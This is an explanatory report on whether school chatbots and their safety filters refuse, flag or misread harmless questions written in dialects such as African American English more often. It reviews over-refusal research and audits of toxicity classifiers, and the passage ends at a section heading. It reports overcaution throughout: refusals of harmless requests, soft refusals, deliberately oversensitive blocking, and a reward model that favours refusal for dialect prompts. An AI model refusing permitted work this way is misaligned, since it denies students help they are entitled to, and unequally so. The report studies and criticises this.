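# Unequal refusal rates for students who speak nonstandard dialects

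## How a school chatbot decides not to answer

Many schools give students a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions with a large language model, for homework and practice. Because the users are children, the companies that make these chatbots add safety software, which sometimes blocks harmless questions. It may do so more often when students write in a nonstandard dialect or are still learning the school's language than when they write standard English, the variety that schools teach and most published text uses. This report calls that difference unequal refusal. Nobody appears to have published a count of refusals by dialect in a working school chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from related systems, such as filters for social media posts, so applying it to students requires inference.

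Linguists define a dialect as a variety of a language that a particular group speaks, with its own regular patterns of sound, grammar and vocabulary. Standard English is one dialect among many. Calling a dialect "nonstandard" means only that schools teach and reward a different one, not that it is defective or lacks grammatical rules.

Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), which some researchers call African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). Singlish, or Colloquial Singaporean English, is the informal English of many Singaporeans. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia speak varieties called Aboriginal English, and Indigenous peoples elsewhere have their own varieties of English. Multilingual learners, by contrast, use another language at home and are still learning the language of the school, so their messages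 may contain learners' errors or mix languages.

### One question on its way through the filters

In an invented example, a student reading *Macbeth* types, "How come Macbeth still be killing people when he already king?" A classmate types, "Why does Macbeth keep killing people when he is already king?" The two questions mean the same thing. In African American English (AAE), "be" in this position marks a repeated action, and speakers can leave out the "is" in "he is already king". Researchers call two such messages a matched pair. If a chatbot consistently treats them differently, the wording is the likely reason.

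The checks around a chatbot make up its moderation layer. Companies rarely publish theirs in detail, but Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a system for adolescents already in production. It starts with a word list. The team collected about 20,000 harmful keywords and ranked them by odds ratio, which is the odds of a word appearing in an unsafe message divided by the odds of it appearing in a safe one. They added 1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If a word appeared in 90 of 1,000 unsafe messages and 10 of 1,000 safe ones, its score would be (91/911) ÷ (11/991), or about 9. After experts edited the results, 350 words remained on the severe list. The editing mattered because phrases such as "commit crimes" and "having sex" can score high but also appear in ordinary questions about law and health.

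Both *Macbeth* questions contain "killing", so a list with that word on it would block both at this step, and each student would see a preset notice or an error. A word list disadvantages dialect speakers when it includes a word they use in a harmless sense. Selecting words by odds ratio could put such a word on the list if the collection of safe messages contained little dialect.

Next, a trained classifier called a guardrail model scores the message for harm. The one in EGS scores each sentence between 0 and 1 and keeps the highest score. A message at 0.04 or below goes straight to the chatbot, and the system blocks anything above 0.92. Everything in between goes to a module that sorts it into one of seven risk categories, or a safe fallback, and attaches instructions for a careful reply. If the standard English question scored 0.03 and the dialect version 0.05 (these scores are invented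 too), only the student who wrote in dialect would get the careful reply, even though the scores are nearly the same.

That treatment can leave a question unanswered. When a user asked for urban horror stories, the language model Qwen listed several. With EGS attached, it replied that such stories may cause anxiety or disturb sleep, and suggested talking to a trusted person if the user felt stressed. Fei and colleagues present this as good pedagogy, and it may be for some children, but it would not help a student who needs to write about a murder in a play.

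The team chose the two thresholds by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair with the best F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harm the classifier catches. This procedure doesn't check whether results differ between groups of students. The team warns that filtering may lead to "underrepresentation of minority linguistic styles and dialects", but gives no results by dialect.

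Other products also require someone to set the threshold for blocking. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, and tells them to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that they may need to recalibrate when the model is upgraded, so a school's filter could become stricter or looser without anyone at the school changing a setting. Microsoft rates content by severity, and its default filter for text models blocks anything rated medium or higher.

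MagicSchool, a platform for schools, uses a language model to judge whether student messages show possible self-harm or distress. In Anthropic's customer interview *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, MagicSchool says that students send 8 to 10 million messages a month and that false alarms about self-harm and distress fell threefold. It gives no breakdown by dialect, so false alarms might have fallen equally for every group or much more for some than for others.

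A message that clears the filters reaches the chatbot model, which may still refuse to answer. Developers train models to decline some requests, and MagicSchool adds instructions to decline others based on age and school context. An over-refusal occurs when a chatbot or its filters turn down a harmless request. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found over-refusal rates from 0.26 percent to 40.70 percent in 21 models that anyone can download, several of them now old. Across the models, over-refusal had almost no correlation with how often a model complied with harmful prompts (r = −0.03).

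The same study found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 16 percent of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. This result concerns whom a prompt mentions. Measuring how the writer's own dialect affects refusal requires matched pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect.

The last check is on the chatbot's reply. A second classifier in EGS scores it in stretches of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cuts it off if any stretch looks harmful. A decent answer about Macbeth has to mention murder, so this check could cut off either student's answer. But if the chatbot answers both students in standard English, this check is less likely to treat them differently than the checks on what the students wrote.

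Some designers accept many false alarms at this point. In *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025) describe Aila, a lesson planner that England's Oak National Academy offers teachers. They deliberately made its output check oversensitive, and the check has no access to the teacher's request. It may block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" when only the title has been written, even though the finished lesson, on religious views of such weapons, would have suited 15- and 16-year-olds.

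### Refusals that a student can and cannot recognise

In a hard refusal, the chatbot says explicitly that it will not help, for example by telling the student that it will not discuss killing. In a soft refusal, such as the reply about horror stories, it gives no help but does not say that it is refusing. Asking a student to rephrase a clear question has the same effect. A silent refusal is any block, soft refusal or pared-down answer that the student cannot recognise as a filter's decision. An AAE speaker who is asked to rephrase may well conclude that the question was badly written.

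In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that 90 percent of the refusals were explicit and 70 percent gave an ethical reason. In 2 percent of cases, a safety filter stopped the request and returned only an error, which they call a "maximally bare refusal". Because every prompt was harmful, these figures don't measure how often models refuse harmless questions. But a student whose harmless question triggered the same training might get the same moral lecture.

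It is hard to tell from a single reply which part of the system produced it. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures and sorted the refusals into error messages, replies repeated word for word, and newly worded refusals. They attribute the first two to moderation rules outside the model and the third to the model's training. To detect silent omissions, they had to compare each answer with what most of the other models mentioned. A student who gets one thin answer about Macbeth has nothing to compare it with, except perhaps a classmate's answer.

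### Who gets the alert, and who can appeal

A flag is a mark on a message that triggers a block, a warning or an alert to an adult. On Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, a flag sends an alert by email and inside the product. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, the alert goes to the parent if the child's access comes through one. In a school account, it goes to the teacher who set the assignment or, outside assignments, to the primary teachers of all the student's district-synced classes. Districts can also have serious cases sent to administrators. Alerts to teachers look the same regardless of severity, so a mistaken flag on the *Macbeth* question would reach a teacher in the same format as a flag on a real threat.

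The system may also reject a message. According to Khan Academy's *What are the Community Guidelines for Khanmigo?*, students who violate the guidelines can lose access temporarily or permanently. A student who lost access by mistake can submit an appeal form, and a student can report a single wrong flag by messaging the support team.

Khan Academy acknowledges in *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* that a system that puts safety first will sometimes flag appropriate content, and mentions human review alongside the language models. A second undated help page, *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?*, instead names OpenAI's technology and lists cost-effectiveness as an additional design priority.

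MagicSchool lets each district choose whether to flag or block messages in each category. If a message is blocked, the student sees a notice written by the district and can continue the conversation. If it is only flagged, a teacher receives an alert and the student may not notice. MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* lists threats and self-harm among the urgent categories, and hate speech, off-topic use and "spam or nonsense" among the less urgent ones. The last of these covers gibberish, which makes it an obvious category to test with unfamiliar spellings and mixed languages. The company says its system considers the whole conversation and ignores exaggerations like "this homework is killing me". MagicSchool explains elsewhere that after a flag, the teacher can lock or pause the chat room or remove the student. Its help pages do not describe any way for students to appeal.

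The penalties are harshest at Mathspace, which runs a maths tutor named Milo. Mathspace's *MiloAI just got safer* sets out three levels of risk. Rude language gets a warning. Medium-risk messages, such as requests for violent instructions, bring a one-hour ban, then a twelve-hour ban, then a permanent one. A high-risk message, such as a credible threat or a clear statement of self-harm intent, brings an immediate permanent ban. The teacher gets the transcript and can ask for the ban to end, so a student who wants to contest it must first persuade the teacher.

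Another education platform, Mindjoy, is more direct with the student. Its *Moderation* (2025) says that the platform immediately tells students why a message cannot go through, and that its text filter works best in English. The default policy blocks even factual questions about violence, so it could block both versions of the *Macbeth* question. That would be over-refusal, but it would treat the two students equally.

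### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that a filter wrongly flags. Developers often measure it on sentences with alarming words but innocent meanings, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4 percent for a guardrail model on one set of these sentences. A single rate like that can hide the fact that a filter wrongly flags one group's messages more often than another's.

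| Group | Harmless messages | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard English | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Nonstandard dialect | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

A company could accurately describe this gap as one percentage point, while a critic could just as accurately say that dialect speakers face twice the risk. Readers need the two underlying rates to judge either claim. The gap becomes more visible over a school year. If errors occurred at random, a student who sent 50 harmless messages would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one wrong flag at a rate of 1 percent, and about a 64 percent chance at a rate of 2 percent.

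Overall accuracy barely reflects this disparity. The filter handled 1,970 of the 2,000 messages correctly, or 98.5 percent. If dialect speakers sent only one message in twenty, as they might on a large platform, its accuracy would be 98.95 percent. A filter that treated everyone as well as this one treats the standard English group would be 99 percent accurate.

Missed harm, the opposite of a false positive, is harmful content that the filter fails to flag. Raising the threshold for a flag usually reduces false positives but lets more harm through. A low flag rate for dialect speakers could therefore mean that the filter is missing threats or pleas for help in their dialect. To find out, a tester needs to measure both error rates for each group, using messages that someone who knows the dialect has checked for meaning.

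## Why software can misread dialect as hostile or unclear

Software can mishandle a harmless question in dialect in two ways. It may score the question as hostile, and then a filter blocks it or alerts a teacher. Or it may fail to understand the question, and then ask the student to rephrase, flag the question as nonsense or answer a different one. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. For example, removing a word from a block list does not help a model that cannot parse the sentence around it.

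Researchers have found signs that software misreads dialect as hostile or unclear, and have traced some of these errors to training data. Almost all of these studies measured labels, scores and probabilities rather than refusals, so although they explain how unequal refusals could arise in a school chatbot, they cannot show that they do.

### Grammar, spelling and words with two meanings

Most of the research concerns AAE. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, set its grammar beside standard English with pairs like these:

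| Feature | AAE | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | I be at the office by 7:30 | I'm usually in the office by 7:30 |
| Dropped copula (a missing form of "to be") | They walking too fast | They are walking too fast |
| Negative concord (several negatives, one negative meaning) | He don't want no teacher yelling at him | He doesn't want any teacher to yell at him |
| Remote past "been" | I been knowing that | I've known that for ages |
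| Unmarked possessive | Somebody car was parked out there | Somebody's car was parked out there |
| Existential "it" | It's some coffee in the kitchen | There's some coffee in the kitchen |

Someone who reads "I be at the office" as a mistake for "I am at the office" misses that the speaker is regularly there. Misreading negative concord, the use of two negatives to express one negation, is riskier because it can reverse the meaning. If a boy says "I don't want no teacher yelling at me," a reader who cancels the two negatives will think he wants a teacher to yell at him. Readers can misunderstand other varieties of English, such as Aboriginal English, in different ways.

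AAE is traditionally a spoken variety, and people who type it often spell words as they say them. "Finna" comes from "fixing to" and means "about to", "tryna" is "trying to", and "Imma" is "I'm going to". Brock University's *Research tackles AI bias against Pidgin English* (2025) gives the example "these ppl irking my nerves", which means "these people are getting on my nerves". The example is only partly dialect, since "ppl" is ordinary texting shorthand. A filter that misreads "ppl" would also misread messages from many students who speak standard English.

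Some words are insults in one variety and neutral or friendly in another. Many Black speakers have reclaimed the N-word and use it among themselves without insult. AAE speakers also use "ass" for emphasis. In the tweet "ain't none wrong with yo ass", for example, "yo ass" means "you". Harris and colleagues ran that tweet through two classifiers. The first labelled it hate speech and the second labelled it abusive. When they changed "ass" to "butt", the first classifier labelled the tweet "normal", but the second still labelled it "abusive".

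### Swear words or grammar

That tweet came from an experiment that tested which features of AAE trigger hate speech classifiers. The team trained two classifiers on separate sets of human-labelled tweets, then ran them on 50,000 tweets that a dialect detector rated at least 90 percent likely to be AAE. One classifier labelled 28.5 percent of the tweets offensive and 0.9 percent hate speech. The other labelled 19.9 percent abusive and 5.4 percent hate speech. Nobody had checked these tweets for real abuse, but the team expected little hate speech among them because Twitter had left them up.

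Next they took about 6,000 tweets with swear words and swapped in milder words of similar meaning. The share that one classifier labelled offensive fell from 96.2 to 64.1 percent. The share that the other labelled "abusive" fell from 67.8 to 51.0 percent, and the share it labelled "hate speech" fell from 27.9 to 5.5 percent. In a hand check of 50 tweets, only 78 percent had both lost every swear word and kept their meaning. *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, by Bose, Pandey and Fund, repeated this test and broadly confirmed the result, though the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacement words.

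Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues searched the tweets for phrases typical of four kinds of AAE grammar. The share of matching tweets labelled offensive ranged from 25.4 to 28.7 percent across the four, close to the overall 28.5 percent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The team compared AAE tweets containing the listed phrases with AAE tweets in general, many of which presumably had dialect grammar that the list missed. The list also included "gonna" and "wanna", which speakers of many varieties use, and only 138 tweets matched the category that covers negative concord. To isolate the effect of grammar, a tester would have to change a sentence's grammar and leave its other words alone. The team lists this comparison as future work.

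*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools, using statistical controls to hold grammar and meaning constant. Most of the tools still showed bias against text with many African American English (AAE) expressions.

Vocabulary, then, is the best-supported cause of the hostile misreading. This is mildly reassuring for homework questions, which presumably contain less swearing than tweets. "How come Macbeth still be killing people when he already king?" has two features of AAE grammar but no reclaimed or emphatic words. Its one alarming word, "killing", is also in the standard English version. Students who write to the tutor as they would to a friend are more likely to be misread as hostile.

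### What the training text contains

Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Very little of this text is AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 open collections of pretraining text and found that AAE made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in the general-purpose ones. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009 percent, or about one document in 110,000.

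Part of the shortage comes from filters that developers run before training. C4, a widely used collection, was filtered to remove pages that contained words on a block list. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 AAE documents without the block list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37 percent, compared with about 8 percent of documents overall. Filtering also changed the kind of AAE that remained, making the dropped copula, which had been the most common feature, far less common.

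Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists. The team tested 16, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the English associated with white Americans. Those 13 included some that check whether a page is in English and others that check whether it is toxic. So both misreadings occur before a chatbot is built.

These counts depend on an automatic dialect detector that makes many mistakes. When three AAE speakers read a sample of the C4 documents it had flagged, they found AAE features in fewer than half, and in only 23 percent of those where the detector was most confident. Many were lists of search terms or rappers' names, and one was in Hawaiian Creole. The true share of AAE may be even smaller, although the detector must also have missed some.

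The remaining text is often a poor sample of how people talk. About 12 percent of the supposed AAE documents in C4 shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. Of the documents that did contain AAE features, the readers judged 51 percent unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating AAE in their advertising. A model trained on this material would learn from few examples of teenagers asking ordinary questions in AAE, and from many in which the dialect appears alongside swearing and performance.

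The link from scarce data to poor understanding is an inference, because Deas and colleagues did not train models on varying amounts of AAE. But models do handle dialect badly in ways consistent with that link. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, found that three models underused and misused AAE grammar when writing the dialect, and reproduced stereotypes. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even frontier models identify English dialects with less than 70 percent accuracy and systematically mistake other varieties for American or British English. A model can misname a dialect and still understand the message, so that figure doesn't measure how often models misunderstand.

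### Scoring replies and "correcting" dialect

After pretraining, developers train a model further to give replies that people like. Many use a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. Dialect can partly determine whether an example is labeled "unhelpful" or "unsafe", because it can affect how people judge the example and what the reward model learns from their judgments.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 benchmark items, each with a prompt, a better reply and a worse reply. They used rules to rewrite all three in AAE, then checked how often each model still scored the better reply higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 of the 17 models.

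In one error, the prompt asked where to euthanise a sick dog. A reward model gave the higher score to a reply that offered sympathy and suggested a vet when the replies were in standard English, but to a refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," when they were in AAE. The rewriting rules had left the question unchanged, so the user's dialect cannot have caused the difference.

Another item had the opposite error. For the standard English prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", a reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave a PIN. When the prompt and both replies were in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), it scored the reply that gave a PIN higher. A chatbot trained on such scores could refuse dialect speakers too often or not often enough.

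The rewriting is a weakness of this test. In earlier work, AAE speakers rated one set of the rules about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to unnatural wording. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts from tweets, other online sources and speech, with human translations. On these pairs, six reward models scored the standard English versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher and two showed no clear difference.

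The reward models consistently scored standard English replies above African American English (AAE) replies, even when the prompt was in AAE. Students may not mind getting replies in standard English. In research that Mire and colleagues cite, AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A school tutor mainly needs to understand a student's dialect, which is a separate ability from imitating it.

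*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six finished models that anyone can download also favour standard English over African American English (AAE). It used a language model to translate 17,479 real AAE tweets into standard English, then split each version into an opening and a continuation. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole set, all six assigned higher probability to standard English continuations even when the opening was in AAE.

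Results were less uniform when the researchers asked the models to choose between the two continuations. After AAE openings, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 close to 50 percent. Gemma-3 was the exception, choosing AAE 63.4 percent of the time. That result may not be reliable, because Gemma-3 chose AAE only 42.9 percent of the time on a separate set of test tweets.

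This audit measured which wording each model assigned a higher probability, and in every model the bias towards standard English was strongest for negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Harris and colleagues had found that grammar had almost no effect, but they measured hate speech labels. The two results could both be right if unfamiliar grammar mostly makes text harder for a model to predict, while swear words make it look hostile.

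"Correct" is a loose term for what the audit found. A model that assigns a higher probability to standard wording may still have understood the AAE. The sentiment results are more worrying because that task requires the model to interpret the message. Depending on the model, 13 to 48 percent of posts received different labels (positive, negative or neutral) in AAE and standard English, even after the researchers excluded cases where translation might explain the change. They don't report whether the models rated the AAE versions as more negative. The two least consistent models also changed many labels between two AAE versions of the same post, so part of the inconsistency is due to general instability.

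The researchers then used activation steering to try to change the models' behavior without retraining them. They recorded each model's internal activity on AAE text and on the matching standard English text, and averaged the difference. While the model ran, they added some of that average difference at the four layers where their tests suggested it would help most.

Steering made the models choose AAE continuations after AAE openings 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Light fine-tuning, the best alternative tested, produced a gain of 6 to 12 points. Even so, the steered models matched the dialect only 50 to 66 percent of the time, and agreement between the sentiment labels for the two versions rose by 4 to 14 points. Steering also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on standard English by less than 5 percent in five models and by 19 percent in Phi-3. The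 researchers did not test whether steering changes what a model refuses.

### Stereotypes about the writer

A model may understand a message and still associate its dialect with bad character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted a 1960s experiment in which listeners judged speakers from recordings in different languages or accents. They gave models matching texts in African American English (AAE) and standard English and measured which adjectives the models associated with each text's speaker. The prompts did not mention race.

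Language models associated African American English (AAE) with more negative adjectives even when the prompt didn't mention race. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, study co-author Dan Jurafsky lists "dirty, stupid, or lazy" among them. The tests covered models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, according to the article. When the prompt named Black people explicitly, the adjectives were much more favourable. Larger models were no less biased against dialect, and training on human feedback widened the gap between what models produced about Black people and what they associated with AAE. A company that checks its chatbot only with prompts that name racial groups could therefore miss a bias against dialect.

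Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted, although neither tested the year's strongest commercial models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated AAE worse on nearly every trait, but most of the gaps were small to moderate. The largest were for articulation (0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a medium effect), incoherence and lack of sophistication. The models also rated AAE as ruder and more aggressive. If these ratings indicate how a chatbot treats a student, it is at least as likely to ask the student needlessly to rephrase as to accuse them of hostility.

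Showing a model both tweets together widened the gaps, by an average of 52 percent in DeepSeek-V3. This is similar to how a program compares essays or job applicants to rank them. A safety filter usually scores each message by itself, so the smaller gaps from showing the tweets separately are a better guide to what it might do.

Telling the models which tweet was in AAE also widened the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model when they compared tweets side by side. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's results, but the two findings may be compatible. Hofmann and colleagues named a race while Kondapally's team named a dialect, and developers have probably worked harder on reducing bias when race is named.

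The other study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), comes from Dalhousie University in Canada. It used prompts about choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and gave ten open models 260 statements in four varieties: standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. Negative adjectives were on average about 17 percent more probable after AAE than after standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin had a similar effect. They were less probable after Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety, than after standard American English, which suggests that prestige matters as well as race.

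The effects are small, especially when compared with a control. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect statements with trivial preferences, such as liking red or liking blue, the probabilities of the adjectives also moved, and dialect moved them only modestly more. The direction was fairly consistent. AAE made negative adjectives more likely in all ten models for roommates and in nine for neighbours, but on average it hardly did so for tenants. In a safety filter, a shift of this size would matter only for messages already close to the threshold.

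Rewriting a tweet in standard English tends to tidy it up as well, so some of the difference between the versions may come from formality. Orji therefore went a little too far in telling the university, in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". In addition, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.

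The study's most useful result for school chatbots may be that the language varieties the models predicted worst also drew the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. Average perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 243 for AAE and 195 for Nigerian Pidgin, against 71 for standard American English and 46 for Nigerian Standard English. If the link holds up, scarce training text is a common cause of the hostile and the unclear misreadings. But the correlation rests on four points, one for each variety. Stereotypes also may not explain every shift. In the roommate test, AAE made "dirty" more probable, but it also made "clean" more probable by a smaller amount, so the models were probably reacting in part to unfamiliar text, and not only to an idea of who wrote it.

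## Audits of toxicity classifiers on real posts

The best-known evidence that filters treat dialects unequally comes from audits of toxicity classifiers, programs that score how rude or hateful a text is. When researchers ran these classifiers on large collections of tweets, the classifiers nearly always flagged tweets in AAE more often than tweets in other English. The two groups of tweets also differed in subject and in swearing, so it is harder to tell how much of the gap was due to dialect.

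### Finding dialect in 59 million tweets

An audit like this needs many tweets sorted by dialect, but Twitter did not record its users' dialect or race. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) used location to estimate dialect. They took 59.2 million tweets sent by 2.8 million people in the United States in 2013, and looked up the racial makeup of the small census area, usually 600 to 3,000 people, that each tweet came from. A statistical model learned which words were typical of which neighbourhoods, then combined each tweet's words with the sender's usual locations to estimate how much of the language was AAE. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood could still get a low estimate if its words were more typical of other places.

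To check the model, the team looked for features that linguists already associated with AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were more common in the language that the model linked to Black neighbourhoods. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in the AAE tweets as in tweets in what the researchers called "white-aligned" English, which the model linked to mostly white neighbourhoods.

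The study tested whether software could recognise and analyse the tweets as English; it did not test for toxicity. A popular language detector, langid.py, classified 13.2 percent of the AAE tweets as another language, compared with 7.6 percent of the white-aligned ones. The team read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's detector had classified as non-English, and only three were clearly in another language. SyntaxNet, then a leading program for analysing sentence structure, correctly identified 64 percent of the grammatical relations that the team checked in AAE tweets and 80 percent in white-aligned tweets.

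These language identification tools are now a decade old, but a school filter that first checks whether a message is in English could also fail to recognize a nonstandard dialect as English. It would then treat a student's question as gibberish rather than as an insult.

### Two audits in 2019

Three years later, two teams used these tweets to audit hate speech classifiers. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. The classifiers relied on single words and short phrases. The team then ran all five on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote white-aligned English.

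| Tweets used for training | Label | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16,849 tweets, labelled for racism and sexism | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| 6,909 tweets, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 24,783 tweets, found by searching for slurs | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 20,360 tweets, labelled for harassment | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
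| 91,951 tweets, partly a random sample | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Racism was the only label that a classifier gave significantly more often to white-aligned tweets, and it was rare in both groups. The largest gaps came from a dataset that Davidson had helped build two years earlier. The classifier trained on the largest dataset also labelled AAE tweets as spam 1.9 times as often as white-aligned tweets. This matters for schools because MagicSchool, for example, has a category for "spam or nonsense".

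These percentages are flag rates, not false positive rates. Nobody had read the millions of tweets to decide which were abusive, so some of the flags may have been correct.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, came closer to counting errors. They trained neural networks on two of the same datasets and tested them on held-out tweets from those datasets, which people had already labelled. Among tweets that people had not labelled offensive, the first classifier called 46.3 percent of AAE tweets and 9.0 percent of white-aligned tweets offensive. The second classifier wrongly labelled 26.0 percent of AAE tweets and 4.5 percent of white-aligned tweets "abusive".

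These error rates are a slightly inaccurate measure of how often a filter would flag harmless messages. If people had labelled a tweet as hate speech and the classifier labelled it only as offensive, that counted as a wrong "offensive" label, even though a filter would have been right to flag the tweet.

The first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAE (94.3 percent) than for white-aligned English (87.5 percent). This is presumably because people had labelled most of the AAE tweets in that dataset offensive, so a classifier that nearly always predicted "offensive" would usually match their labels. A company that checked only accuracy for each dialect would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

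Of the tweets that people had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, the second classifier marked 30.5 percent of the white-aligned ones as normal, compared with only 4.2 percent of the AAE ones, although it also raised more false alarms on AAE tweets.

### Telling annotators who wrote a tweet

A classifier learns from people's labels, so Sap and colleagues also tested whether those labels depended on what the labelers knew about the writer. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets. Another also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the writer's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

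| What the workers saw | Offensive to me | Could offend anyone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

The share of AAE tweets that workers thought could offend someone fell by about 9 percentage points when they knew the dialect and by about 12 when they knew the writer's race. Fewer workers were offended themselves when they knew the writer's race, but the smaller drop for dialect was not statistically significant.

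The experiment shows that better instructions can change the labels, which is useful to anyone building a filter, but it doesn't establish that the workers had misjudged the tweets because they didn't know who was speaking. The instructions for the second and third groups also told them that certain words, including the N-word and the suffix "-ass", are harmless when Black speakers use them. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may simply have followed that advice or tried not to seem prejudiced, as the team acknowledges. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of being told how to judge it.

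The labels also depend on who the annotators are. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48 percent of the people who labelled the largest of their five datasets were in Venezuela, and they may not have known AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises a 2022 study led by Sap, which found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

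The error rates from the 2019 audit are less reliable because it treated human labels as the truth. If an annotator wrongly called a friendly AAE tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the audit counted that as a correct flag. The real false alarm rate for that dataset could therefore be higher than 46.3 percent.

Replacing the human annotators with language models might not help. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic. The direction of this bias is better supported than its size, since only 121 of the study's 304 tests across models and traits were statistically significant.

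### toxic-bert in 2025

The 2019 classifiers were built for research. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a classifier that anyone can download and use. Its developers further trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on comments that people had labelled as toxic. Ghimire took 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in standard American English from Blodgett's collection, using only tweets that the dialect model gave a probability above 80 percent of being in the relevant dialect.

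| Average score (0 to 1) | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Ghimire reports that the model scored AAE 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate", meaning hatred of a group. The second ratio compares two very small numbers. The AAE average was 0.046, far below any threshold a filter would normally use, although a few tweets with very high scores could account for it. Scores for threats, which tend to bring the harshest penalties in school products, hardly differed.

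An average doesn't show how many messages a filter would block, so Ghimire also varied the threshold for "toxic" from 0 to 1. The model flagged more of the AAE tweets at every setting except the two extremes, so a school could not have removed the gap by choosing a different single threshold.

Ghimire calls these flags false positives, which assumes all 20,000 tweets were harmless, though he acknowledges this may not be true. The two sets of tweets also said different things, so he goes too far in concluding that the model penalises one group "for saying the exact same thing in a different dialect".

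### Is the gap really about dialect?

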